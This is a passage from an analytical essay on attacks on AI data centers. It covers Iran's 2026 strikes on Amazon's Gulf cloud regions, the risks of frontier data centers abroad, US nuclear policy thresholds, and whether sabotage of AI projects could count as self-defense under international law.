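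Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf were disrupted for more than 24 hours. Many came back within days. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet that lost its website, moved it to another AWS region and restored the missing data from local copies.

The damaged sites took far longer to recover. At the end of April, Amazon expected recovery in the UAE to take several months, and 37 services there were still listed as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On September 15, the company announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. The Bahrain region was also still offline, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then, and Amazon was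 replacing the damaged infrastructure.

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was targeted deliberately because such centers supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work, but Kahn notes that it was not publicly known whether the strikes had affected any military computing. The claim about Bahrain is also hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that the drone landed near the building. Iran may have aimed at the data center and missed, or it may have taken credit for an accident.

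Amazon responded by urging customers to leave the region. By September, the UAE was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A separate American military response is impossible to identify because American forces were already bombing Iran when the drones struck.

Iran then treated technology companies as targets for retaliation. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) reports that on March 31 the Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 firms they accused of assisting in assassinations. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain facility with cruise missiles in response to an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Neither Amazon nor either government confirmed this, according to TechSpot's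 *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The Bahrain region had been offline for months, so even a successful strike would have been mainly symbolic.

These attacks are good evidence that a government at war will treat commercial data centers as fair targets, and that cheap drones can close them for months. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the *Financial Times* that destroying some of the cooling units could take a data center offline, so drones may not need to hit the chips.

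The attacks are much weaker evidence about peacetime sabotage. Iran was already under attack, so it was not deciding whether to start a war. It wanted to harm the United States and its partners, and there is no public sign that the damaged sites were training a frontier model. Unlike China, Iran has no nuclear weapons. The quick recovery of banks and apps is also weak evidence that a frontier project would recover quickly. A delivery company can rent a few servers in another country, but a frontier project that lost its main site would need many thousands of spare chips to resume training from a checkpoint.

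### Data centers on foreign soil

The Gulf strikes also showed that frontier data centers built abroad can become targets in disputes that have nothing to do with superintelligence. In May 2025, Trump announced agreements to build such data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The largest, Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, has a planned capacity of one gigawatt, and its backers include OpenAI and Nvidia. Small Wars Journal reports that on April 3, 2026, an Iranian general published a video threatening to strike Stargate UAE if Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iran's power and desalination plants.

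Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes several risks for the United States. Host governments can use their laws to compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. They may also gain leverage over American decisions in a crisis, because moving a data center is slow and expensive. No agreement with the host can guarantee the site's physical safety, and air defenses and reinforced buildings are expensive and may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones.

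Brookings warns that if the United States came to depend on training clusters abroad that would take a long time to replace, it might have to make new commitments to defend them. Brookings compares this to American dependence on chip factories in Taiwan, but doubts that AI infrastructure will become as concentrated. The paper begins a nine-month research project and does not yet estimate how likely these dangers are.

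New commitments could deter an attack on a data center, but they could also turn one into a wider war. If China sabotaged an American company's project in Abu Dhabi, the attack would damage American property on Emirati territory. Washington might want to retaliate from bases in the UAE, while the Emirati government might want to play down the incident and keep trading with China. Emirati police and intelligence services could also control much of the evidence about who was responsible.

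Any legal obligation to defend a site depends on the country that hosts it. NATO members agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger their mutual defense clause, and they decide case by case. When the drones struck in March, the United States had close military ties with the UAE and Bahrain but no comparable treaty with either. A saboteur might therefore see a Gulf site as a safer target than one in Texas, but could badly misjudge how the United States would react.

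*If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the United States may come to rely on the Gulf for rapid growth in AI, while Gulf states rely on American technology to diversify their economies. If that happens, the United States would have a reason to defend data centers there, regardless of its treaty obligations.

### The nuclear threshold

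The most extreme escalation would be a nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's public statement of nuclear policy, in arguing that the United States could deter Chinese sabotage. Under the review, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces or the systems that command them and warn of incoming missiles. The passage does not name cyberattacks, but a sufficiently destructive one would fit.

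The Biden administration's 2022 review was more restrained in tone. It called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons but also kept them as a deterrent to a narrow range of other attacks with very serious consequences. The administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first but decided against it.

The 2022 wording may not describe how the second Trump administration would act. A president can change nuclear policy without the consent of Congress and has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, so a government planning sabotage would have to assess the president as well as the documents. For such a government, the difference between the 2018 and 2022 reviews matters less than what they share, because under both a devastating non-nuclear attack could lead the United States to use nuclear weapons.

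Most cyber sabotage of an AI project would fall far short of what might prompt an American nuclear response. A nuclear threat over a corrupted training run would be hard to believe, especially against China, which could retaliate in kind. The threat would be more believable if sabotage blacked out a large region and killed many people, or disabled a missile warning system. An attacker could disable a warning system by accident if military and commercial systems shared equipment, and American commanders might then have only minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack was under way. American nuclear policy therefore gives a saboteur a strong reason to keep its operations narrow, but little reason to abandon them.

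### Self-defense or coercion

Governments would also argue about who had started the fight. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) calls threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call them self-defense. They argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, and that threatening to disable the project can be a proportionate response.

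The disagreement is about whether a state may treat a dangerous capability as an attack. The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with an exception for self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". A dispute between the United States and Britain over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837, produced the traditional test for when a state may act before it is attacked. The test requires a need for self-defense so immediate that it leaves no time to deliberate and no other choice.

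A training run would rarely meet that test, even if its owner might use the finished model for conquest. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak. The legal scholars' proposal to let a state act before it loses the chance would help Hendrycks and Khoja's case, but it would also let any state that feared a rival's technology decide for itself when to attack.

The danger of losing control of an AI is an even weaker basis for claiming self-defense, because an accident is not an attack. States facing grave and imminent peril can separately plead necessity under international law, but most lawyers do not accept that plea as an excuse for using force.

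Cyber sabotage may not legally count as a use of force. Governments usually judge a cyber operation by its effects, so malware that destroys a power station could count as force, while malware that makes an AI model slightly worse probably would not. The smaller operation could still violate the victim's sovereignty, but it would not entitle the victim to respond with military force. Sabotage damaging enough to stop a superintelligence project therefore most needs a legal justification and is most likely to give the victim a right to self-defense.

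The law on attacking data centers is different in wartime. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* treats Iran's strikes as part of an armed conflict that had already begun. In such a conflict, an attacker may target a data center that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, as long as the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. In peacetime, a data center's military usefulness would not by itself make an attack on it lawful.

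Secrecy also makes it harder for a saboteur to claim self-defense. The UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defense to the Security Council immediately, which a government cannot do while denying involvement.
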